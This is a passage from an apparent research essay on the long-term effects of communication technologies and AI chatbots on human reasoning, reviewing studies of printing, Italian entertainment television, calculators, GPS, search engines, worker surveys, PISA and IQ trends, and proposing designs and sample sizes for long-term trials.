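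Records from 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire suggest that printing contributed modestly. The odds of a city holding its first trial were about 30% higher after a decade with nearly three editions of the manual than after a decade with one. Trials in nearby cities also made a measurable difference, but being close to a city that had printed the manual did not. Magistrates seem to have learned from their neighbours as well as from books. The size of printing's contribution is uncertain because the records don't show who read the manual, and religious conflict was also rising in these years.

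Economists had found no evidence that printing affected national productivity or incomes. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked at cities instead. Cities where printers set up presses before 1500 grew 60% faster over the next century than otherwise similar cities, although they had not grown significantly faster in the century before. Printers might still have chosen cities with good prospects, so Dittmar also estimated the effect using cities' distance from Mainz, the German city where Gutenberg worked. The method of casting metal type began as a secret known to a few men there, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early, for reasons that had little to do with their own prospects. Dittmar's estimate is that an early press made a city nearly 80% larger by 1600 than it would otherwise have been, but the margin of error runs from almost no difference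 to about three times the size.

Nearly all the extra growth in cities with early presses was in ports. In inland cities the advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Dittmar thinks this is because printers sold manuals on arithmetic, bookkeeping and exchange rates, which were most valuable to merchants who could ship goods cheaply by sea. Only 16 of the ports in this comparison had an early press, so the exact figures are uncertain. Over three centuries the printing cities' lead shrank, and in Germany they fell behind other cities. Dittmar connects this with the wars of religion, which printing had helped to bring about by spreading the Reformation.

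The growth of cities shows that cheap text made some places more attractive to live in, and the popularity of the manuals suggests that useful knowledge was part of the reason. But growth is an indirect measure of how well people think, and it doesn't show that anyone became better at weighing evidence.

The organisation of the printing trade also mattered. In *New media, competition and growth*, Dittmar studied more than 7,000 printing firms and used the early deaths of owners as accidental shocks to the market. A death badly damaged the owner's firm, but it brought new printers into the city, and the extra competition lasted. Luck therefore partly determined whether a few firms dominated a city's printing.

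### Entertainment television in Italy

Television offers the best evidence on how a medium affects people who grow up with it. Until 1976, Italian law allowed only the state to broadcast. After that it allowed private channels, but only local ones. In the early 1980s the businessman Silvio Berlusconi bought up local stations and built them into a national network, later called Mediaset. It showed soap operas, cartoons, sport and quiz shows, and had no news programmes until 1991. In 1985 about half the population could receive it well, and by the end of 1990 almost everybody could.

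*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) compares places that could watch Mediaset a few years earlier than others. It calculates how strong the signal was in each municipality in 1985 and how strong it would have been without hills. Two neighbouring towns at similar distances from a transmitter could have very different reception because of a ridge between them, so which town had the better signal was close to random.

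Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994. His party, Forza Italia, did about one percentage point better in municipalities with earlier access, and the difference lasted through five elections, until 2008. In 2013 it disappeared, but the same places gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party led by a former comedian. Durante and colleagues also used surveys of individuals. The table shows the estimated effect of a signal one standard deviation stronger, a typical difference between municipalities.

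| Age in 1985 | Voted for Forza Italia | Numeracy score in 2012 | Interested in politics | Mainly watched Mediaset's news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | +7.8 points | −15.5 | −12.8 points | No clear effect |
| 10–54 | No clear effect | No clear effect (tested up to age 38) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| 55 or over | +9.8 points | Not tested | No clear effect | +16.6 points |

The youngest and oldest groups watched the most television, but it seems to have affected them differently. Older viewers became attached to the channels and kept watching when biased news began to air. People who had watched as children scored lower on numeracy 27 years later, by about a quarter of the standard deviation among adults. Durante and colleagues suspect that television displaced reading and other demanding activities. They cite Norwegian research that also found lower test scores among men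 exposed to entertainment television as children, and American research that found educational programmes helped.

The numeracy result is much less precise than the election results. Its margin of error runs from about 1 point to 30, and the fall in literacy could be due to chance. The researchers also matched people to the signal where they lived in 2012, although some had grown up elsewhere, which probably made the estimates less accurate. Durante and colleagues report the same pattern in the version they published in 2019.

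The link between the lower scores and the votes is less certain. Durante and colleagues inferred it partly from Forza Italia's greater appeal to less educated voters and Berlusconi's use of simple language. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, propose instead that the programmes changed people's values. Viewers might have come to admire wealth and celebrity, for example, without becoming worse at reasoning. Both could have happened, and the lower numeracy scores would still need an explanation in either case.

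### Calculators, navigation and search engines

Calculators, satellite navigation and search engines are closer to AI in that they take over a mental task directly, but most of the evidence on them covers much shorter periods.

When cheap calculators reached schools in the 1970s, many parents and teachers feared that children would stop learning arithmetic. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) combined the results of 79 studies. Average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally got better at arithmetic on paper. But sustained use seemed to harm the basic skills of fourth graders, who are about nine and still learning the methods that calculators replace.

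These results reflect how schools chose to use calculators. Teachers usually taught written methods too, and many exams included papers without calculators, so pupils had a reason to learn them, like Go players preparing for tournaments. England removed calculators from its national mathematics tests for 11-year-olds altogether in 2014. So the studies don't show what would have happened if schools had stopped teaching arithmetic.

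Limited evidence suggests that satellite navigation weakens spatial memory. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in a virtual environment. Those who had used GPS most over their lives had the worst spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Thirteen of the drivers were retested three years later, and those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined most. The follow-up was very small, and drivers whose sense of direction was getting worse may have used GPS more for that reason. Dahmani and Bohbot found no sign that heavy users had started out with a poor sense of direction, but a study this small can't rule that out.

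Search engines became the best-known example of a tool said to weaken memory. In one experiment in *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011), people who had just faced hard trivia questions were slower to name the colour of computer-related words, which suggested that the questions had made them think of computers. In another, people who typed out trivia remembered less of it if they expected the computer to save it.

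The first result was one of those that failed to replicate when Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with larger samples. The result on saved information has held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well when they had reason to trust the saving process. This looks more like a sensible division of labour than a decline in memory. Storm and Stone (2015) also found that people who saved one list of words before studying another remembered the second list better. All these experiments were brief, so none shows whether twenty years of searching changes how well people remember things they never meant to look up.

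### Slow effects that few people predicted

The setting in which people used a tool often mattered more than the tool itself. Among the Vai, schooling improved reasoning scores, but literacy in the Vai script alone did not. Printing presses benefited port cities far more than inland ones, and children who used calculators kept their arithmetic skills when teachers continued to teach arithmetic. The same chatbot could therefore have opposite effects in two countries whose schools examine pupils differently.

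The delays matter just as much for interpreting today's evidence. A test of Italian adults in 1990 would probably have found no effect of Mediaset on numeracy, because the people it affected were still children. Trials that find no harm among adults who use AI for a month can't rule out a similarly delayed harm or benefit.

Early predictions about new communication tools tended to be partly right but to miss important effects. Socrates' warning that writing would weaken memory was partly right, since few people now memorise long epics. But he also expected readers to have only the appearance of wisdom, and he did not foresee what people could do with a shared written record. Italy justified its state monopoly on broadcasting by saying that it would keep programmes impartial and objective. Yet the political effect of the private network Mediaset on young viewers seems to have come from cartoons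 and soap operas, which it showed long before it broadcast news.

These regularities come from only a few cases, and historians choose to study tools that turned out to matter. Later generations also judge a tool by standards it helped form. People who have spent their lives reading will naturally think it was good to exchange memory for books, and may struggle to see what their ancestors lost.

### Whether AI breaks the pattern

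AI may differ from earlier tools like the calculator because it produces arguments and judgements. Books have always supplied judgements too, but readers had to apply them to particular cases, which a chatbot can do for them. Kramer's witchcraft manual told magistrates whom to suspect and what counted as proof, but a magistrate still had to apply it to the woman in front of him, and in doing so he might have noticed that it made no sense. Human advisers are a closer precedent. Rulers and rich people have long had secretaries and lawyers to argue and judge for them, and many could still think for themselves. But nobody measured how their reasoning changed, and they were few enough that a society could survive their mistakes more easily than those of a whole population.

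AI also adapts to its user, whereas Mediaset broadcast the same soap opera to every home. This could be an improvement. Socrates complained that a written text can't answer questions or choose its readers, and a chatbot partly fixes both problems. Adaptation also doesn't automatically make AI more influential, since tailoring arguments to the individual made them only very slightly more persuasive in the large persuasion trials.

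The more serious difference may be that readers no longer share a common text when AI adapts its answers to each of them. The error correction that Eisenstein described worked because many readers had the same page and could tell the printer what was wrong with it. Private answers lose this benefit, as happened when programmers moved their questions from Stack Overflow to chatbots. The loss isn't inevitable, because most people use the same few models and could publish the answers they receive. But that would take effort, whereas printing gave readers a shared text automatically.

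AI has spread much faster than printing. Fifty years after Gutenberg's first press, 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had none, while ChatGPT reached over a billion weekly users in about four years. Printing's slow spread gave people time to work out which printers to trust, but schools and courts have much less time to adapt to AI.

Even when a technology spreads quickly, its effects can take years to appear. Mediaset's reach grew from half the population to nearly all of it in about five years, but its young viewers still had to grow up before they could vote or take an adult numeracy test. If AI follows the same course, its largest effects will be on people who are now under ten, most of whom won't be adults until well into the 2030s.

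## What users report and experts expect

Surveys can already record what people have noticed about AI and what they expect from it, without waiting for today's children to grow up. Some surveys ask AI users about their own thinking. The answers show where users believe they make less effort, but not whether they reason worse. Opinion polls show what the public expects, which affects what voters and parents will accept, though a majority can be wrong about the future. Surveys of experts draw on knowledge that most people lack, but experts don't always forecast their own subject well.

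### Workers' accounts of their own thinking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week, nearly all of them ChatGPT users. Each described three real tasks, which gave 936 usable examples. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically and how confident they were in the AI and in themselves. They also compared the effort that six mental activities took with what they would have taken without AI. These activities come from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that many schools use.

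| Activity | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 5% |
| Judging quality | 55% | 16% |

Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. One nurse, for example, checked a leaflet that ChatGPT had written for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. But a sales representative with a daily quota had little time to think about what the AI produced.

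Judging quality was the activity that most often became harder. Participants' comments suggest this was partly because they spent less time finding information and more time verifying it. A lawyer complained that ChatGPT tended to make things up to support whatever point he was arguing, so he had to check its claims by hand. AI may therefore change which kinds of thinking people practise as well as how much they think. After ten years, a worker might be very good at finding faults in an argument but out of practice at building one.

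People were less likely to report critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI. The odds were roughly half as high for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. For example, someone who reported critical thinking on 59% of tasks would be expected to report it on about 42% if their confidence in the AI were one point higher. By contrast, the odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in people's own ability.

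Lee and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish that trust in AI causes people to be careless. People may trust AI more on tasks it does well, where checking is less necessary. The analysis accounted for only three broad types of task, so it couldn't rule this out. People who check an AI's answers may also trust it less because they find its mistakes.

Self-reports have a more basic weakness, because people can't report that they have stopped checking the AI's answers if they haven't noticed. Some participants also seem to have confused doing less work with doing less critical thinking, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer. The sample was young, with 72% under 35, and it left out anyone who had tried AI and given it up.

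The survey suggests one way harm could build up. In their comments, 55 participants said they hadn't thought critically about some tasks because the tasks were trivial. That is reasonable for any single task, but Lee and colleagues connect it with a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When machines take over routine work and leave people only the exceptions, people lose the practice they need to handle them. Some participants had found a way around this. One studied the corrections ChatGPT made to an important email, and his later emails needed fewer. But only 13 of the 319 participants said they thought critically in order to develop their own skills.

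### AI use and critical-thinking scores

Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) is often cited as evidence that AI weakens thinking. In a survey of 666 people in the United Kingdom, Gerlich found that those who used AI tools more had lower critical-thinking scores. The correlation was −0.68, where −1 would mean that AI use predicted scores perfectly. People who used AI more also reported more cognitive offloading (relying on tools to do mental work), which Gerlich proposes as the link between AI use and lower scores.

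AI use can correlate strongly with lower test scores without causing them. Suppose 100 people enjoy difficult thinking, and each scores 80 on a test and uses AI for two hours a week. Another 100 dislike it, and each scores 60 and uses AI for six hours. The heavy users would score 20 points lower even if AI had never changed anyone's score. This explanation is plausible because, in the cognitive-surrender experiments, people who got less enjoyment from thinking were more likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answers.

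Gerlich measured AI use and critical thinking at the same time, so the data can't show which came first. Experiments that assign AI use at random avoid this problem, but they have mostly tested people minutes later. Gerlich's participants had used AI in ordinary life for much longer, so a causal effect would be important if it is real. To support that interpretation, a survey would have to follow the same people over time and find that their critical thinking scores fell after their AI use rose, and fell by more than the scores of similar people who used AI less.

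### What the public expects

Americans are more likely to expect AI to harm people's thinking than to improve it. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 US adults whether increased use of AI would make people better or worse at certain skills. For thinking creatively, 53% said worse and 16% said better. The gap was much smaller for solving problems, where 38% said worse and 29% said better. Adults under 30, who use chatbots most, were more pessimistic about creativity than those aged 65 and over.

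The question didn't specify a date or whether people would still have AI while solving problems. Someone who expects better solutions with AI and worse ones without it could reasonably give either answer. The question was also about people in general, so respondents may have been thinking of everyone except themselves. The young adults' pessimism could come from experience or from news coverage of students who cheat.

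A poll like this is weak evidence about what will happen to reasoning, but public expectations can affect the outcome. Parents who fear that AI will stop children learning to write may press schools to hold exams on paper. If that worked, children would still learn to write, and the forecast would look wrong partly because people had acted on it.

### What 272 specialists in AI risk ranked

A Delphi study asks experts the same questions in several anonymous rounds and shows them each other's answers and reasons in between. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three. The experts considered 24 risks, several of which concern reasoning or shared information:

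- "false or misleading information" that AI spreads inadvertently
- "loss of consensus reality", in which personalised misinformation leaves people without shared facts
- "disinformation and influence", which covers deliberate campaigns
- "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on AI and misplaced trust in an emergency
- "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes people delegating key decisions and becoming "cognitively enfeebled"

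All the experts chose up to three risks that most concerned them for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Disinformation and influence came third with 22.1%, loss of consensus reality tied for fourth with 21.6%, and overreliance came eighth. These shares are less impressive than the ranks suggest, because random choices would have given each risk up to 12.5%.

The experts also rated how severe the harm would be, but only for risks they knew well. They spread 100 points across five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. False information ranked fifth in average severity, at 3.44 out of 5, just below the top score of 3.49, while overreliance ranked 20th. The experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies took no new measures.

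The severity scale may explain much of the difference between eighth and 20th place. It covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democratic norms, but not loss of skill or poorer reasoning. If a population reasoned slightly worse each year, the scale would hardly register it until the decline caused a listed harm, such as death or financial loss. The scale did, however, list a breakdown of shared truth as an example of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that the scale missed some of what worried the experts, though they add that people may worry more about prominent risks outside their own field.

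For the same reason, the 12.8% figure is weak evidence of how AI will affect thinking. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide inability to tell what is true. An expert who expected AI errors to cost companies a lot of money could give false information a high rating without expecting anyone's reasoning to change.

The experts' probabilities may be too high. Even assuming practical countermeasures, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, though for much larger disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people. Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. They also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes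 much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, did.

The researchers invited specialists in AI risk, and some experts volunteered. People who choose to work on a danger probably worry about it more than their colleagues do. About 79% of participants came from Europe or North America. The study also asked only about harms, so an expert who expected AI tutors to improve the next generation's reasoning had nowhere to say so. Agreement between rounds doesn't correct either problem, because the experts were reading the views of people selected in the same way.

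The five-year limit may be the most serious gap, because effects can take much longer to appear, as the Italian television study suggests.

### Essays about complacency

In essays, experts can consider longer periods and explain how they think a change would happen. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, published *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, which contains 15 essays from a 378-page collection by hundreds of experts. The centre assumed that AI would probably play a much larger part in people's decisions, and asked how people might embrace or resist this, what new vulnerabilities might arise and what would make people resilient.

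Rosalie Day, who co-founded a company that serves clinical researchers, expects most people to accept AI with "a despondent shrug", as they accepted smartphones. The writer Maggie Jackson considers complacency the greatest danger, but she thinks people usually adopt a technology without much thought and become more deliberate later. She sees early signs of this in universities that are returning to oral or handwritten exams. Jamais Cascio, a futurist, expects AI to weaken people's ability to think critically and recognise problems over the next couple of decades. He doubts a backlash will stop this and has more hope that someone will build better AI. He thinks advanced machine minds will probably make the second half of the century better.

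These essays are useful for the mechanisms they propose, and they show that people who fear the same harm can disagree about whether society will correct it. They can't show how common the fear is. The essays in this chapter agree about complacency partly because the editors grouped them by theme. In an earlier Elon project, *Being Human in 2035* (2025), about 300 experts also answered multiple-choice questions. More of them expected AI to harm than to help people's willingness to think deeply about complex ideas, but the reverse was true for decision-making and problem-solving.

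Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence when they all rely on the same few studies, because each additional essay adds little to what those studies found. Jackson cites the essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, along with findings that frequent AI users score lower on critical thinking. Cascio treats AI as the established cause of a decline, referring to "the measurable decline in critical thinking skills arising from LLM use", but correlations like Gerlich's can't show causation.

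### Making a vague prediction scorable

Someone who predicts how AI will change a culture by 2050 may never find out whether the prediction was right, and has probably made few like it before. So nobody has a track record showing whose views about culture deserve the most weight. Vague wording also makes predictions hard to check. If people in 2040 use AI constantly, Day could call that a despondent shrug whether or not they complain about it.

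A prediction with a number attached can still be too vague to score. In 2030, people could disagree about whether the world had suffered a "breakdown of truth and trust", and about whether AI was to blame. To make a prediction scorable, forecasters have to specify who will be measured, how, by when, and what result would count as wrong.

The Elon chapter warns that people will stop questioning AI. Lee and colleagues provide a baseline that could make this precise:

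*Researchers will repeat the 2025 survey in 2030, with the same questions and the same method of recruitment. Workers will report critical thinking in fewer than 50% of their examples, compared with 59% in 2025.*

Forecasters can now give probabilities, and the Brier score can measure the accuracy of those probabilities. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

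| Forecaster | Probability given | Score if the share is below 50% | Score if it is 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Undecided | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sceptic | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

A forecaster can get one question right by luck, so forecasters would need to answer dozens to show skill. They would also need to agree in advance how to resolve a question if nobody repeats the survey, or if the new respondents are much older than the first group.

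The precise version loses part of the original meaning. The share could fall because AI had become so reliable that workers had less need to check it, which isn't what the essayists fear. A second question could ask what share of workers will notice a serious error that researchers have planted in an AI's answer. If both shares fell, the warning would look much better supported than if only the first did.

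Neither question would show that AI caused the change. To address causation, people could forecast the result of a planned randomised trial, such as whether adults who used AI for a year would score at least three points lower on an unassisted reading test than adults who didn't. An optimist could predict a gain in the same trial. If forecasters did well on many such questions, their predictions for 2050 would deserve more attention, though skill at predicting the next five years may not extend to the next 25.

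## How effects over decades could be measured

Forecasters can only score predictions about reasoning if somebody measures reasoning in the same way for long enough. Nobody has yet done this for chatbot users. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of trials of repeated chatbot use, which lasted three to 12 weeks. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) found no study that tested people's attention, writing and working memory over several years of LLM use. It proposes testing people every six months for three to five years and comparing them with a control group.

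### Obstacles to a long trial

The control group would be the hardest part. Few people would agree to avoid AI for five years, and those who did would still read AI summaries in search results and letters that colleagues had drafted with chatbots. People who already avoid chatbots aren't a fair comparison, because they probably differ from users in other ways. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. The assigned kinds of chatbot conversation had no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, including loneliness, which could be a cause of heavy use as easily as a result of it.

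AI also changes during any long study. The results of a trial that began with the first version of ChatGPT would now apply to a system that almost nobody uses.

People drop out of long studies, and those who leave may be the ones AI affected most. Suppose AI lowers the scores of a quarter of users by 10 points and leaves the rest unchanged. The average falls by 2.5 points. If half of the affected users quit because they find unaided tests tiring, the average among those who remain falls by only 1.4 points, and recruiting more people wouldn't correct this error.

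The effects of age, birth year and calendar year are hard to separate, because any two of them determine the third. If 30-year-olds in 2040 reason worse than 30-year-olds did in 2020, the cause could be growing up with chatbots, or something that affected people of all ages between those years. The Italian television study avoided this problem because the signal reached some towns years before others.

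Researchers also have to decide what counts as good reasoning. A test without AI would miss a worker's new skill at catching a chatbot's mistakes, but allowing AI might make the test mostly a measure of the chatbot's performance.

### Test scores that fell before chatbots

Test scores collected over decades are the closest thing to a record of how well populations reason. They also show how easily people could blame AI for a decline that began earlier.

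Average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade during the twentieth century, according to research cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. It later stopped or reversed in several countries. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019) reports that in Norway, which tests young men for military service, scores began to fall with men born after 1975. Those men took the test from the mid-1990s onwards, so chatbots did not cause the decline.

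Bratsberg and Rogeberg found the same rise and fall when they compared brothers with the same parents. This rules out genetic explanations and points to a change in the environment, though they don't claim to know what changed. To study AI, researchers could similarly compare siblings who were 6 and 16 when ChatGPT came out, since they share a home but first encountered chatbots at very different ages. Younger siblings may differ from older ones anyway, so researchers would have to subtract the usual gap between such siblings before 2022.

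The OECD's PISA tests measure how well 15-year-olds do in reading, mathematics and science. Between 2015 and 2025, average scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics (OECD, 2026). Fifteen-year-olds typically gain about 20 points in a year of school. But reading scores had peaked in 2012 and science scores in 2009, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. Mathematics scores fell by a record 15 points between 2018 and 2022 (Cormann, *International launch of PISA 2025*, 2026), and pupils took the 2022 tests before ChatGPT's release.

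The change since 2022 is harder to interpret. Reading scores fell another 14 points between 2022 and 2025, about half of the decade's decline. By 2025, 46% of pupils in OECD countries used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. AI may have contributed to the fall in reading, but science scores did not change over the same three years. IBTimes UK's *Federal Test Data Shows US Students Are Still Behind Pre-Pandemic Levels* reports that a separate long-running US test found no significant change in 13-year-olds' reading or mathematics scores between 2023 and 2025. Those scores had begun to fall in 2012.

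In PISA, pupils who used AI for tasks such as summarising texts or drafting scored about 20 points lower in science than those who didn't. This comparison doesn't show that AI use lowered their scores, because struggling pupils may ask for more help. Pupils who used AI every week for general purposes did about as well as non-users.

A more informative test would be whether reading scores fell most in the countries where pupils' chatbot use grew most. The OECD made a similar comparison for school closures during the pandemic. Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks in early 2020 and later had no significant change in reading scores, while Sweden closed none and its scores fell by about 21 points. This suggests that the length of closures isn't the main explanation for the declines, though countries also differ in many other ways.

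The OECD's PIAAC survey measures adults' literacy and numeracy, and 27 countries and economies have taken part in it twice. Literacy fell in 11 of them, was stable in 14 and rose in two, according to the OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed*. The second round took place in 2022–23, too early for chatbots to have had much influence, so it is useful mainly as a baseline for later rounds.

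PIAAC also helps separate ageing from differences between generations because it samples people with the same birth years at two ages. In nearly half the countries, older adults' literacy dropped by more than 20 points since the first round. The OECD also reweighted the second sample to match the first in age, sex and immigrant background to check how much of the change came from a different mix of people.

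### Changes in the tests and in effort

Test scores can fall because the questions have become harder, even if people reason as well as before. An old vocabulary test, for example, may contain words that young people no longer hear. The review *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* describes research that attributed the decline in Norwegian scores partly to outdated vocabulary questions and to people's reliance on digital tools for arithmetic. It also mentions a recent study that points to changes in how the tests work.

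To compare test scores across years, researchers check whether people of equal overall ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly in every year, a property called measurement invariance. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, tested it with 19,474 German pupils who had to complete sequences of geometric figures. The questions worked the same way in each year, so the researchers concluded that the fall in scores, about five IQ points in a decade, was real. Most of it (73–87%, depending on the method) had happened by 2018. They speculate that pupils now spend less time on activities such as reading maps and solving puzzles. But in Austria, IQ test scores rose between 2005 and 2018, according to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*. A decline in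 one country or on one kind of question therefore needn't reflect a general loss of ability.

People may also try less hard on the tests. In most countries, pupils reported making less effort on PISA in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. They gave more answers that were fast and wrong, and their scores fell most in the later parts of the test and on questions with long texts. Lower effort could be seen as a flaw in the measurement, or as part of what the test should measure, since someone who won't finish a long argument can't judge it well. Researchers could find out how much effort affects scores by paying a random half of the pupils for correct answers.

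PIAAC's designers kept many old questions so that rounds could be compared, and added others about judging online information to suit how people now read. They allowed for the extra uncertainty this change introduced. A fifty-year study of AI's effects could likewise keep a fixed core of questions and update the rest, for instance by asking people to find the error in a chatbot's answer.

### Trials for a world where everyone uses AI

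A trial can compare people who use AI more with people who use it less, or people who use it in different ways, so it doesn't need people who never use it.

In randomised encouragement, researchers offer a random half of the participants something that makes AI use more likely, such as a free subscription and lessons. They then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they accepted it. If the offer raises AI use by 20 percentage points and average test scores by 0.2 points, the average effect on people who started using AI because of the offer is 0.2 points divided by 20%, or one point. This assumes that the offer affects scores only through AI use. If the lessons also taught people to check sources, the estimate would include the benefit of that teaching as well as the effect of AI. The result is also weak evidence about the effect on people who would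 have used AI, or avoided it, regardless of the offer.

Staggered introduction works for schools or whole regions. A country might give an AI tutor to a third of its schools each year, in random order, and compare the schools that have it with those still waiting. That comparison ends once every school has the tutor, but researchers can keep comparing pupils who started at eight with those who started at ten, even as adults. The design measures only the tutor's additional effect, because many pupils will already use chatbots at home. If governments choose the order instead of randomizing it, the best-funded schools may go first, and their funding could account for some of the difference in results. This problem is larger when comparing countries.

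A browser extension can change how a chatbot behaves without the AI company's help. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes an extension for the discussion site Reddit that looks up which condition a participant is in, replaces posts on the page accordingly and records how the participant responds. Participants' votes and comments stay in the browser and the researchers' database and never reach Reddit. A similar extension for chatbots could make them give half of the participants a hint before an answer. Because it would work with each new model, researchers could study the same feature for years.

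Such studies are still small and short. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes an extension that recorded people's ordinary chatbot use for a week, then warned them about potentially concerning answers in the second week. Since everyone got the warnings then, the study can't separate their effect from the effect of being in the study longer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) asked people to reflect on a chatbot's help straight after a conversation and again after related email activity, but it lasted two weeks and had eight participants, who had to use Chrome on a personal computer. A browser extension misses whatever people do in a phone app, and participants can uninstall it when it annoys them.

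### Periodic tests without AI

Any long study also needs to distinguish changes in people from changes in AI. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) recommends recording how people normally work with AI and occasionally testing them without AI or with a model that stays the same.

Members of a panel (a group that researchers question repeatedly over the years) could take three versions of a test each year: one without AI, one with a model kept unchanged since 2026, and one with the latest model. A fall in the first score would show that people had got worse at working alone. A rise in the second would show that they had got better at working with AI, since that model hadn't changed. If only the third score rose, the improvement would come from the newer model. Researchers would need a model they could store and run themselves, because companies withdraw old ones.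 People might also get out of practice with the old model, which could lower the second score.

### How many people a study needs

Even a small yearly effect could matter over decades, but detecting one takes a lot of people. For a trial with two equal groups, the number needed in each is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which means it would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. If *d* is 0.05, or three-quarters of an IQ point, each group needs about 6,300 people.

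| Trial | Difference between groups | Needed per group at the end | To recruit per group if 40% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone does as assigned, effect of 0.05 | 0.05 | 6,300 | 10,500 |
| Encouragement changes use by 20 points, effect of 0.05 | 0.01 | 157,000 | 262,000 |
| Same encouragement, effect of 0.5 after ten years | 0.10 | 1,600 | 2,600 |

In the second row, encouragement changes the behaviour of only one person in five, so the average difference shrinks to a fifth. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so it rises 25-fold.

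The third row assumes that an effect of 0.05 builds up every year without fading and that the encouragement keeps working for ten years. Neither assumption is likely to be fully true, and an effect that fades between years would be much harder to detect. But if effects accumulate, a long study needs far fewer people than a short one.

Testing people before the trial also helps, because it shows how much of the later variation was already there. If the first and last scores have a correlation of 0.8, each group needs only 36% as many people, or about 2,300 instead of 6,300. Existing panels have an advantage because they already have their members' earlier scores.

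Assigning whole schools rather than individual pupils increases the number of pupils needed, because pupils at the same school tend to have similar scores. Across OECD countries, 31% of the variation in science scores is between schools. If researchers tested 25 pupils per school once, they would need about 53,000 pupils in each group instead of 6,300. Comparing each school with its own earlier results would avoid much of this increase.

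### Scoring the quality of public debate

Researchers can score transcripts, some more than a century old, to assess whether a parliament or a town council argues better than it used to. Tests of individuals can't show this. Coders using the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen, Jürg Steiner and colleagues published in 2003, rate speeches in which someone makes a demand. They score several features separately, including how well speakers justify the demand, whether they appeal to the common good, how they treat opposing arguments and whether they propose a compromise. The table illustrates the scale for justification with the high-street debate.

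| Score | Justification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No reason | "Keep the high street open." |
| 1 | A reason with no clear link to the demand | "Keep it open. Think of the school." |
| 2 | One complete justification | "Keep it open, because closing it would send traffic past the school and endanger children." |
| 3 | Two or more complete justifications | The same, plus an explanation of how closure would cut the shops' trade |

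The index doesn't measure accuracy, so a speaker can score 3 with two false claims. A councillor who reads out a speech written by a chatbot will also probably score well without having weighed the arguments. Researchers could reduce this second problem by concentrating on unscripted exchanges, such as replies to interruptions.

Software could score far more speeches than people can. Mitchell and colleagues warn that programs which infer psychological traits from text are only weak approximations and need careful validation. Scoring debates seems to call for the same caution, especially if a language model gives higher scores to arguments written in the style of language models. Human coders would have to score a sample from every period, preferably without knowing the date. Even then, a change in the scores wouldn't show that AI was the cause, since parties, voting rules and television coverage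 also change.

### Nine centuries of moral change in a simulation

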